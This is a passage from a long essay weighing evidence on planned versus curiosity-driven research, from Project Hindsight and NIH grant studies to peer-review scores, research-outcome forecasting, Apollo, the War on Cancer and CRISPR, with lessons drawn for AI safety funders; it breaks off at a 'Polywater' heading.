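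Going three steps back also covered only 13 to 21 years, about as long as Hindsight's window. For surfactant, steroids and ventilation, the share of basic research roughly doubled or more over those steps, and nobody knows how far it would have risen with more. The new figures therefore do not refute Comroe and Dripps, who in places went back two centuries. Grant's team warned against making too much of the new figures.

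One of its cases supports the older view. In the 1960s Graham Liggins, an obstetrician in New Zealand, was studying how steroids trigger labour in sheep. Lambs born very early usually died because their lungs could not fill with air, but he noticed that the lambs whose labour he had started with steroids had working lungs. He published the observation in 1969, and by 1972 he and a colleague had reported a trial in pregnant women. Grant and colleagues say nobody could have predicted this outcome when the study began. That seems right, but once Liggins had observed the healthy lungs, their possible use was fairly obvious to an obstetrician. A funder who judged the work in 1969 would therefore have faced a much easier decision than one who judged it a few years earlier.

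### Three sponsors and three answers

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Defense Department | National Science Foundation | National Heart and Lung Institute and two foundations |
| Starting points | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations | 10 medical advances |
| Earliest research | 1945 | 1850s | 18th century |
| What they counted | Events | Events | Key papers |
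| Headline result | 0.3% undirected science | about 70% non-mission research | 62% basic research |

The Defense Department concluded that targeted research works, and the National Science Foundation concluded the same of untargeted research. This difference need not involve dishonesty, because each agency asked a question that largely determined its answer. The Defense Department buys weapons, so it naturally asked what had made its latest ones better, while the National Science Foundation, which supports science, naturally asked where the science in an invention came from.

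In 1966 the journalist Daniel Greenberg reported that Hindsight's leaders had first written that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the weapons. Officials at the National Science Foundation and the White House science office expressed concern about how the draft treated basic research, and the published version said instead that recent research had contributed most when it was "oriented". Comroe and Dripps admitted to "strong personal conviction" before they had any results. The editor of the journal that printed their 1974 article urged readers to send copies to their representatives in government.

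Hindsight also shows that the choice of end point can distort a comparison even when it accounts for spending. Between 1945 and 1963, the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If all this money had been equally useful for weapons, the department would have funded roughly 60% of the events. It funded more than 85%. This answered critics who thought the department could rely on other agencies' research, but it does not show that military research was more productive in general, since a study that started from spacecraft would presumably have favoured NASA.

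The backward studies agree that research done shortly before an invention is mostly targeted, and that the share of untargeted research tends to grow as one looks further back. This pattern also holds for most of the advances in newborn care, even within 20 years. It partly supports Bush's claim that practical progress draws on a stock of basic knowledge, but backward studies cannot show how much basic research added nothing useful to that stock.

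### Following projects forwards

A study that follows research forward from publication can measure how often it succeeds. In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues published such a study of 101 papers from leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, all of which had claimed that a discovery held promise for treating or preventing disease. Two decades later, 27 of the discoveries had reached a randomised trial, five had led to a licensed treatment and one was in wide use. Evidently, a discovery with a foreseeable use may never be put to that use. However, the study had no comparison group of papers that made no such promise, so it cannot show whether papers that named a use were more likely to succeed.

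Grant and colleagues also recommended tracing research forwards, partly because all the projects would then start at the same time. Some of the same researchers later did this in Project Retrosight (2011), which followed 29 grants for heart and stroke research. After 15 to 20 years, the basic grants had done better academically, while the clinical grants had done more for health and policy. This compares the two kinds of research more directly than any backward study does. But 29 grants is a small sample, and if basic research takes longer to become useful, 20 years may be too soon to judge it.

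Larger studies have had to use cruder measures. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, labels each grant with categories such as diseases, conditions and research areas. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, trained a program to assign the same categories to published papers. They then compared 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016 with the resulting papers, for a total of about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. They called a category unexpected if it applied to a paper but not to its grant.

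The researchers found at least one unexpected category in 70% of the pairs. The figure fell to 58% when they merged categories that mean almost the same thing, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and to 55% when they also allowed for the program's mistakes. Two experts classified a small sample by hand, and they agreed with the program in 18 of the 19 cases where it had found an unexpected disease.

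Most of the papers stayed partly on target. After merging, only 11% had nothing but unexpected categories. Aslan and colleagues point out that people can cite the 58% to argue for giving scientists more freedom, or the 11% to argue for more targeting.

### Why an unexpected category is not a breakthrough

Suppose a grant to study diabetes produces a paper on how diabetes damages the eye. If the grant's description did not mention eyes, the paper counts as having an unexpected category, even if the researchers planned the work from the start and specialists found the result predictable. The paper may also be wrong or useless. The program only compares the wording of two summaries, so it cannot show whether anyone was surprised or whether the result mattered.

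If unexpected results were especially valuable, they should be more common among the most-cited papers. When Aslan and colleagues repeated their calculations with only the most-cited 10%, 5% and 1% of papers, the results changed by at most 1.4%. Citations are a poor measure of practical value, but this finding doesn't support the idea that the best work is unusually likely to stray from its plan.

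The study also excluded grants that had produced no papers, or none that the program could classify, so it measured where results ended up but not how often grants succeeded.

Its most surprising finding is that papers from targeted grants were about three to five percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category than papers from other grants, after adjusting for grant size and several other differences. People who dislike targeting would expect the opposite. NIH sometimes awards grants this way by calling for proposals on a narrow topic and setting money aside for them, often because Congress wants more work on a particular disease. Such calls grew from 2% of grants in 1985 to more than 25% in 2015.

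The effect is small, and the grants may have differed in unmeasured ways. Other results pointed the other way. Disease-focused grants generally produced papers with a slightly smaller share of unexpected categories, as defenders of basic research would predict. The safest conclusion is that choosing the topic does not stop researchers from finding things outside it.

### From grants to patents and drugs

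Patents and drugs are closer to practical use than papers are. In 2014 Bhaven Sampat, who also worked on the 2024 study, linked NIH grants to papers, the papers to patents that cited them, and the patents to drugs on the market. The law professor Mark McKenna, who reviewed the study for the online law journal Jotwell, reports that nearly half of the drugs led back to a grant in a different disease area.

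The figure was lower for drugs based on patents that NIH-funded researchers held themselves, which is a closer link than a citation. Among those that came from a grant for a particular disease, only 23% were first approved for a different one. An inventor may cite a paper in a patent because they needed its findings, or only for legal reasons, so counting citations probably exaggerates how often research is useful in unexpected places. However, about 30% of the drugs based on researchers' own patents came from basic grants with no disease focus.

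McKenna gives another reason to be careful. Someone who wants to study how cells divide may describe the project as cancer research because a cancer institute is likely to pay for it. If the results then help people with another disease, the outcome looks like luck, although the scientist may have been seeking general knowledge all along.

These studies measure whether the *use* was unplanned, whereas Hindsight, TRACES and Comroe and Dripps mainly examined whether the *research* was. Planned research can have an unplanned use. Viagra, which McKenna mentions, came from a company's targeted search for a heart and blood-pressure drug.

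Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat came closest to comparing planned and unplanned research on a large scale, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017). They followed more than 365,000 NIH grants awarded over 27 years. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced papers that patents later cited. They counted a grant as more applied if it focused on a disease, involved patients or came from a targeted call for proposals. They found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and whether patents cited its results.

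This is better evidence than any of the backward studies, because the researchers counted the grants that no patent ever cited. It contradicts both the expectation that applied research is more useful and the expectation that basic research is. But it has two large gaps. Many patents are worth nothing, so basic and applied grants could be cited equally often and still differ greatly in value. NIH also approved all these grants for broadly medical purposes after expert review, so even the "basic" ones were not random projects driven by curiosity.

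Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matt Clancy published a follow-up, *What If NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025). They identified the grants that NIH would probably have rejected if its budget had been 40% smaller. More than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had patents that cited research from at least one of those grants. This is a reason to be cautious about cutting the budget, but the study starts from successful drugs and does not show that any of them depended on the grants. It also does not show whether those grants funded more basic research than the rest.

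### What a funder can infer

The evidence supports the claim that useful results often turn up outside the area a funder was paying for. In American medical research, this happens between about a quarter and a little over half of the time, depending on the measure. There is much less support for the separate claim that researchers are more likely to produce something useful when they have no use in mind. The only large comparison that followed research forward in time found no difference, and Retrosight found that clinical grants did more for health within 20 years.

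The large studies average over thousands of ordinary projects, so a single discovery as important as Darwin's would barely change their results. They therefore don't test Ngo's claim about the very greatest discoveries, and we don't know how often either planned or unplanned research produces them.

These findings suggest that a funder can set the topic and still leave room for surprises. NIH's targeted calls produced at least as many unexpected categories as its other grants, and the scientists behind the most widely used military research knew what the engineers needed without working on any one weapon. A funder could sensibly choose the problem but let researchers follow a result that leads somewhere else. Liggins would have needed that freedom if his funder had paid only for work on what triggers labour.

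AI safety funders have a reason to value unexpected uses less than NIH does. When a cancer grant helps people with heart disease, NIH has still achieved its purpose. A safety grant that unexpectedly helps developers build more capable systems may do harm, so a high rate of unexpected uses is not necessarily good. Research can also take a long time to become useful. In TRACES, untargeted research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation it contributed to, and in newborn care the papers three steps back were typically 13 to 21 years older than the newest ones. Someone who hopes to use results within ten years would have to rely mostly on existing basic knowledge, or have good reason to think AI research moves much faster than medicine did.

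## Can reviewers tell which early research will succeed?

Every camp relies on somebody's foresight. A funder who demands a theory of impact trusts reviewers to tell a sound theory from a merely plausible one. A funder who backs research on striking phenomena trusts experts to know which ones are worth pursuing, and the DeepMind team trusts short tests to guide work that may matter in ten years. Researchers have measured this kind of foresight mostly in medicine and, since 2025, in machine learning.

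### How often promising work succeeds

A forecaster is hard to judge without knowing how often success happens anyway. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed 101 promising discoveries, only five of which led to a licensed treatment. Failed trials explain little of this low rate, since 19 of the 27 discoveries that reached a randomised trial had at least one favourable result. Even someone who predicted a licensed treatment only after a favourable trial would have been wrong about three times in four.

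Two signs did help. First, discoveries reached human trials about eight times as fast when an author worked in industry, although the plausible range runs from three to 19. Companies may have picked the better discoveries or simply been able to pay for trials. Second, a discovery that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to do so.

When success is this rare, even excellent reviewers will mostly approve projects that fail. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 proposals would succeed, and a panel approves 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. It approves 40 future successes and 190 future failures, so 17% of the approved projects succeed, compared with 5% of all proposals. About five out of six grants still fail, so a funder cannot conclude from a long list of failed grants that its reviewers were bad.

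### What NIH scores predict

NIH panels score each application, and NIH converts the scores into percentiles, with 0 the best. Its institutes then fund applications roughly in order until the money runs out. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the percentile scores of 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the grants' results. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. Li and Agha found this among applicants with similar records, in the same field and year, so the panels were not just rewarding famous names.

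The panels' scores were especially good at predicting very highly cited papers. A score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The scores did not help to identify work that hardly anyone would cite. Lars Lefgren, an economist who was not involved in the study, concluded in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

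Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Ranking one grant from the more-cited half against one from the less-cited half by score would give the right order about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

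The two findings are compatible. In the more pessimistic analysis, grants with a score ten points better had about 96 more citations on average, a large difference given that the median grant had 128. Some of that difference may not reflect reviewers' judgment, because the scores of funded grants improved over the decades while scientists also began citing more papers. Citations also varied far more among grants with the same score, with a standard deviation of about 600. An agency with thousands of grants therefore gains by following the scores, even though luck decides whether a single applicant near the cut-off is funded.

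AI safety funders make far fewer grants than NIH. If a funder compared 100 well-scored grants with 100 badly scored ones, and results varied as much as they do at NIH, chance alone could easily separate the two averages by 85 citations, so a real difference of 96 would barely stand out. Most safety funders are therefore unlikely to learn from their own grants whether their reviewers' scores predict results.

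### Only the winners are visible

Both analyses leave out the rejected applications, because a project that never happened has no results to count. Statisticians call this problem restricted range. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it predicts skill much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

The effect can be large. Let *ρ* be the correlation between scores and later success among all applicants, and let *u* be the spread of scores among the winners divided by the spread among all applicants. If success rises with the score in a straight line, the correlation among the winners is

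*r* = *ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²)

If the funder takes the top fifth of evenly spread scores, *u* is 0.2. A correlation of 0.4 among all applicants then falls to about 0.09 among those funded, and the share of variation that the scores explain falls from 16% to less than 1%. Fang and his co-authors found 0.8%, which is about what we would expect even if the panels were fairly good at judging the full set of applicants.

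It does not prove that the panels are good, since nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out. The straight line also cannot continue downward indefinitely, because a project cannot have fewer than zero citations. NIH funded a few applications with scores worse than 50, about 1% of the total, and these did better than expected from their scores. But officials had picked them as exceptions, so their results are weak evidence about the rest.

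Restricted range also doesn't solve the practical problem. An institute that can fund only one application in ten has to choose within the top fifth, where scores hardly help, except that grants scoring 2 or better had clearly more citations. Fang and colleagues accept that panels can distinguish strong applications from weak ones across the full range, but they object to fine distinctions and suggest that NIH could choose among the strong applications by lottery.

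### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

If panels systematically mark down unusual proposals, Ngo's worry about losing the next Darwin would apply even to funders who never ask for a theory of impact. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether evaluators do this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

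Boudreau's team randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that they gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones. Because the assignment was random, closeness itself must have caused the difference, probably because specialists notice more faults. The effect is large enough to matter to a funder, since ranking the proposals using only the closest experts moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150. A safety funder who sends interpretability proposals to interpretability researchers, and agent-foundations proposals to generalists, may end up favouring agent foundations even if those proposals are no better.

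The team also found that the most novel proposals scored lower. They measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs in a proposal that had not appeared together in earlier research. A little novelty raised scores, and only the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower. This evidence is weaker, because researchers cannot randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. Before the team adjusted for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as the number of references, the drop in scores was about a tenth as large and could have been zero. The team found this reassuring, because it suggests that other differences between proposals had been hiding the drop rather than creating it. But the result depends heavily on these adjustments, so it is reliable only if the team chose them well.

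Even if reviewers do mark down novel projects, they might be right to do so. According to the summary of the experiment in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, evaluators may expect such projects to fail more often, but if funders always act on this expectation, nobody runs the experiments that could show it to be wrong. Boudreau's team did not follow the projects to see which ones succeeded, so their study of reviewers' behavior does not show whether the reviewers were mistaken.

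### Risk at renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, separate novelty from risk. (This is Wesley Greenblatt, a physician, not the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.) The theory that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was highly novel, for example, but fairly easy to test. They examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015 and asked whether researchers who had taken more risks were less likely to have their grants renewed. About 45% of the grants won renewal. The last column compares the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth:

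| Type of risk | What counted as risky | Drop in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later papers cited the work but ignored the research it built on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | The work combined topics that were new to the researcher | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | The work combined topics that no comparable NIH grant covered | 4.0 points |

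Novelty, by contrast, was associated with a higher chance of renewal. This seems to contradict the medical school experiment, but Boudreau's evaluators saw a short proposal for work that nobody had done, whereas a renewal panel can look at several years of results. Reviewers may well dislike novel ideas less once they have seen some of them work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that Veugelers and colleagues found a penalty for high-risk proposals at the European Research Council too.

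The penalty for pivoting matters most for early-stage research because much of its purpose is to follow surprises. Researchers faced the penalty even when they had announced a change of direction in their original proposal and a panel had approved it. A funder who tells researchers to follow unexpected results will therefore not encourage much risk-taking if the renewal panel then asks why they left their field.

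Azoulay and Greenblatt also argue that the penalty is too harsh. It was generally larger for newer investigators and in more novel areas, where a panel knows least about a project's potential value and has most to gain by finding out. Among the grants that won renewal, the riskier ones generally went on to earn more citations in patents, which suggests that they had to meet a higher standard. But this second argument compares averages, which could differ even if every grant had to meet the same standard. A better test would compare risky and safe grants that only just won renewal.

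Azoulay and Greenblatt could not read the renewal proposals, so they inferred risk from the results of the previous grant. This measure is weak because a researcher who produced one excellent paper and one that everybody ignored counts as a risk-taker, but the panel may have marked the researcher down for the bad paper rather than for taking risks. They do not claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates, only that the two are correlated.

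### Funding people instead of projects

Funders who are poor at predicting which projects will succeed can also choose people and let them pick the projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, does this. It appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH project grants have shorter horizons, and a researcher with little to show at the end may lose the grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants.

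Azoulay and his co-authors estimated that, after adjusting for earlier records, an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number of those papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Appointees also published about 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before their appointment.

The appointees produced more hits and more flops, which people often cite as evidence that freedom brings more of both, but they also published more papers overall. Dividing the estimates for hits and flops by the estimate for total papers suggests that the share of papers that were hits rose by roughly 40%, while the share that flopped hardly changed. On these figures the extra freedom had little downside, although a count of papers misses projects that produced nothing to publish.

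The main difficulty is that the institute tries to appoint people who are about to do outstanding work, and its committees may have seen promise that does not show up in a publication record, so the appointees might have done better anyway. They also gained money and prestige, so a funder who offered only the same freedom might see a smaller effect. But if selection explains much of the difference, the committees must have been good at predicting which people would do outstanding work.

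For AI safety, the study is the best evidence for giving someone like Jack Lindsey a long period without fixed goals. It is weaker evidence for offering newcomers the same terms, because both groups in the study had already done exceptional work.

### Looking for breakthroughs in the literature

A funder could look for signs in the published research instead of asking reviewers. *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* (Townson, 2026) describes how Matthew Davis and colleagues at NIH tried this with 17.2 million biomedical papers. They linked two papers whenever later papers cited both, which grouped the literature into clusters by topic. They built a separate network for each year from 1981 to 2017, using only the papers that existed at the time, and looked for patterns that came before major breakthroughs. The best sign was a high proportion of new papers in a cluster.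 Clusters that led to breakthroughs also merged with others unusually often.

In two four-year periods, 1994–1997 and 2014–2017, the method flagged 18 clusters. Research in 16 of them has since won major awards such as the Nobel Prize. One was a false alarm, and one may still win an award. The breakthroughs ranged from fundamental biology to clinical work, so the method did not only find research that was close to clinical use.

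This is an impressive record, and the signal could appear about five years ahead. But 16 out of 18 shows only that the method rarely raises a false alarm, not how many breakthroughs it missed. The method also relies mainly on a rush of new papers, which cannot happen until other scientists have taken up an idea. When Olah's group launched its Circuits programme in 2020, there were too few interpretability papers for a method like this. The method might help a funder decide which growing field to expand, but not which strange proposal to fund first.

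### Forecasting AI experiments

Machine learning is a good place to test foresight, because experiments often take only days and give a clear score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collects pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. A forecaster reads descriptions of both ideas and predicts which one did better on standard tests.

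Wen's team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past pairs and let it search older papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without that training, the leading models of the time did no better than chance. (The scoring was strict: a model that changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places counted as wrong.)

The team also recruited 25 researchers and gave each pair to five who knew the topic. On 45 pairs, the experts' majority vote was right 22 times and the trained model was right 29 times. The best experts on each topic, whom the team picked after seeing the answers, together got 27 right. This small sample suggests that ordinary experts are surprisingly bad at this task, but it does not show that the model was far better than the best experts. On ideas from 35 unpublished projects, whose results the model could not have seen, it was right 63.6% of the time.

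Models have since improved at the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan found that GPT-5 picked the better of two ideas 61% of the time without special training, while a much smaller model they had trained did so 77% of the time. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the harder task of predicting how much each of many possible changes to an AI system would help. They checked its predictions against 2,653 real experiments, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

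The predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a useless one. Claude averaged 0.51 with no records of earlier experiments and 0.77 when it could read the results of other experiments on the same system. The records also helped when Claude had to choose three candidates out of 16, as a funder might. With them, the loss from missing the best candidate fell by 58% on average.

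Access to records mattered more than the choice of model. In one set of experiments with 13 language models, the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them. Making a model reason for longer added little. Records from other systems also helped, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, but those systems were all small language models at the same stage of training.

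This helps anyone who relies on fast feedback, because each quick experiment also improves the next forecast. It is less useful to funders of early-stage research, who have few records of similar work and perhaps no agreed score to predict.

Outside computing, forecasts are much worse. *SciPredict* (2026) tested people and models on 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. But the experts were right about 80% of the time on experiments they considered predictable and about 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence level. A funder could therefore ask reviewers both what result they expect and how predictable it is, and give little weight to predictions about results they consider unpredictable.

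### A result, its citations and its use

A forecaster can be good at predicting one kind of success and useless at predicting another. Wen's model might correctly predict which of two ways of tricking an AI system works better without being able to predict whether the answer will make future systems safer. In 2024, the DeepMind team could have used a perfect forecaster of this kind to build sparse autoencoders with better technical scores, and it would still have been disappointed when it used them to detect harmful prompts.

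Predicting citations is a different task. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with lasting impact, measures impact by citations, and trains a model to predict which of two papers will be cited more. In one example, the model reaches the right answer partly by considering how general the topic is and how citations build up over time, which are sensible ways to predict popularity. *MIRAI* (2026) describes an older system that used only the text of computational linguistics papers and achieved a rank correlation of 0.44 with their citations.

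A funder who relied on such a model would favour Wentworth's Bob over Alice, because other researchers can cite Bob's toy results but not Alice's failed attempts. The evidence on NIH scores has the same limitation, although Li and Agha also counted patents, which are somewhat closer to practical use.

Safety funders most want to predict whether research will prove useful, and these predictions are the hardest to check. Models learned to predict experimental results and citations from thousands of past cases with known outcomes. In medicine, it took decades to learn which research was useful. AI safety researchers still disagree about whether RLHF, their most widely used method, reduced risk at all, so neither people nor models have a reliable set of past outcomes to learn from.

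If a project aims to uncover hidden goals in AI systems, a reviewer or a trained model could usefully forecast whether its method will find goals that researchers have planted, and researchers could check the forecast within months. The project's theory of impact also depends on developers using the method and on that use preventing harm, but nobody has measured how well anyone can predict either.

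## Planned missions, striking phenomena and fast trials in the history of science

The studies of research funding compared planned with unplanned work. They did not record which projects began with a striking phenomenon, or how quickly researchers could discover that an idea was wrong. Six individual cases can partly fill this gap. They form three pairs, each with a success and a disappointment that shared one of the signs at the start. Apollo and the War on Cancer were both planned around a goal, CRISPR and "polywater" both began with a striking phenomenon, and the Wright brothers and the geneticists who studied "candidate genes" all got quick results. The most useful evidence is what the participants wrote at the time, since a funder could have read it.

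### Two national missions

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked the United States to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the decade. Only one American had been to space by then, for about fifteen minutes. According to *Enchanted Rendezvous*, nobody at NASA's Langley research centre could quite believe the news at first.

Kennedy approved plans based on existing knowledge, as Logsdon stresses in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*. George Low, who ran NASA's manned space flight programme, had finished one of these plans with a small working group in February. In the text, which is in NASA's *Project Apollo*, the group said it believed that a safe flight to the Moon required "no invention or breakthrough". The most serious open questions it listed were whether people could tolerate long periods of weightlessness and how to protect them from radiation, because either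 problem could force engineers to build a much heavier spacecraft. The group expected to learn the answers from early flights and unmanned probes, and it put off fixing the size of the largest rocket until then.

A month before Kennedy's speech, von Braun estimated in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961) that a Moon landing would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one. This was an enormous jump, but mostly in size, since engineers had already flown smaller liquid-fuelled rockets. He advised against counting on nuclear rockets for the launch because their technology was still in its "early infancy". He thought Americans could land in 1967 or 1968 with an all-out effort.

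Astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, although the planners had been wrong about the route and the cost. Low's group had considered refuelling a spacecraft in Earth orbit after six or seven launches, or using a giant rocket called Nova. In 1962 NASA instead decided to leave the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and send down a small lander. The group had estimated a cost of $7 billion, but the whole programme, including the later landings, cost about $25 billion.

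The Moon landing gave cancer campaigners a model. In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran *Mr. Nixon*, an advertisement in the *Washington Post* that asked the president to try to conquer cancer by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who thought that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. According to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, Nixon made the same comparison in January 1971, when he asked Congress for an extra $100 million, and that December he signed the law that launched the campaign.

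The campaigners knew that doctors could do little against cancer. *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, a memo proposing that space scientists and industrialists help plan the effort, conceded that drugs worked well against only four or five minor forms of the disease. Sol Spiegelman, a Columbia University researcher whom the memo suggested for the commission, warned in TIME's *The Politics of Cancer* in 1971 that trying to cure cancer then might be like aiming for the Moon without Newton's laws of motion. By January 1973 the President's Cancer Panel (1973), which oversaw the programme for Nixon, was telling the president not to compare it to a moon shot, writing that the programme was not "accelerated implementation of known basic science".

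The birthday passed without a cure. Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, calculated that the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that by 2023 the rate had fallen 34% from its 1991 peak, and *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes most of the fall to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The campaign therefore looks less like a failure than it did in 1997, but the gains came decades after its deadline, and some of them came from people giving up cigarettes.

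### Do plans need mature science?

Spiegelman's warning includes the hypothesis that end-state plans succeed when people already know the underlying science. It deserves more weight than most explanations of failure because he stated it before anyone knew the outcome. But the two missions also differed in other ways. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* summarises an article by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who argue that research is likely to solve a social problem when a technology acts directly on the cause, there is a fairly uncontroversial way to tell whether it works, and research can improve an existing technical core. Apollo did well on all three. For cancer, even the test of success was disputed. Critics of Bailar's earlier work objected that a death rate for all cancers combined was not meaningful. The vague goal may have hurt the War on Cancer as much as the missing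 science did.

A comparison inside the cancer programme gets around some of this difficulty. In 1973 the President's Cancer Panel named a few diseases for which doctors already knew enough to give patients a good chance, chiefly acute lymphocytic leukaemia in children, and it reported similar progress against Hodgkin's disease and other fast-growing cancers of the young. Twenty-four years later Bailar and Gornik still judged the long effort to improve treatment a "qualified failure", but among the exceptions they listed were the same diseases. Death rates for the major childhood cancers had fallen by about half. (Children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of roughly 530,000 American cancer deaths in 1993, so the total barely moved.)

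This supports Spiegelman's hypothesis but also suggests a change to it. Doctors in 1973 had no theory of leukaemia comparable to Newton's mechanics, but they had drug combinations that already cured some children, and they could run trials to find better ones. A plan may therefore need a partly working method more than a deep theory, although Low's group had both.

The search for cancer viruses had neither a striking phenomenon nor fast trials. In 1964 the National Cancer Institute set up a programme to develop a vaccine, at first against leukaemia. Over 15 years it spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 prices, according to Medical Xpress (2019), which is more than the Human Genome Project cost. This part of the cancer effort had the clearest plan for reaching its end goal, which was to find the virus and then make the vaccine. Its managers borrowed their planning methods from the defence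 industry. But when they started, scientists did not agree that any virus caused cancer in people. It was like "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there", the historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project.

The programme ended in 1978 without producing a vaccine. A committee led by the biologist Norton Zinder had earlier supported continuing the work but called for drastic changes, including a switch from contracts to grants and money for more scientists (The Cancer Letter, *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*). In *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue that the programme still contributed directly to the discovery that cancer can arise from changes in a cell's own genes, and that this discovery undermined the programme. Later vaccines against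 hepatitis B and papilloma viruses prevent many liver and cervical cancers, but the programme had concentrated on a different family of viruses.

Two other large projects fit the hypothesis. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years. Frederick Sanger had published a practical way of reading DNA in 1977, so the project mainly had to make the work faster and cheaper, and it finished two years early. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, aimed to build computers that could reason and converse with people. Its engineers built fast machines for logical inference, but nobody knew how to get from there to general intelligence, and few people found a use for the machines.

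Nuclear fusion is a harder case for the hypothesis. By the end of the 1930s physicists had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, and governments began working towards fusion power in the 1950s. Yet no experiment until 2022 got more energy out of the fuel than its lasers had put in. A defender can answer, probably rightly, that the science of very hot gas was immature. But after any failure someone can point to something that wasn't known, so the hypothesis is only useful if people apply it beforehand. Low's group did this when it listed its unknowns and named the flights that would settle them. Farber thought the country lacked only will, money and planning, and gave reviewers no such list to check.

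### Repeated DNA

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues at Osaka University were studying a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Next to it they unexpectedly found five copies of a stretch of 29 DNA letters, with different DNA of a fixed length between the copies. They described it at the end of their paper and wrote that its biological significance "is not known".

Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found a similar pattern a few years later while studying how microbes in salt ponds cope with changes in saltiness. His microbe was only very distantly related to *E. coli*, which suggested to him that the repeats did something important. His first guess, that they help a dividing cell share out its DNA, was wrong. By 2000 he and his colleagues had found such repeats in about 20 species, and biologists soon named the repeats CRISPR.

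In 2003 Mojica compared the DNA between the repeats with known sequences and found that some of it matched viruses. He concluded that the repeats were part of an immune system that records past infections. Several journals rejected the idea before he published it in 2005, the same year that two other groups reported similar matches. In 2007 researchers at the food company Danisco showed that bacteria used to make yoghurt became immune to a virus when they acquired a piece of its DNA. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues turned the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA, and other groups edited human cells with it within months. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for sickle-cell disease.

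Neither Ishino nor Mojica could have named gene editing as a use. Someone who had given Mojica ten years in 1993 would have ended up with a well-documented puzzle and no application. The uses became clear in stages, much as they had in Liggins's work with lambs. By 2007, a yoghurt company could see why immune bacteria would be valuable.

### Polywater

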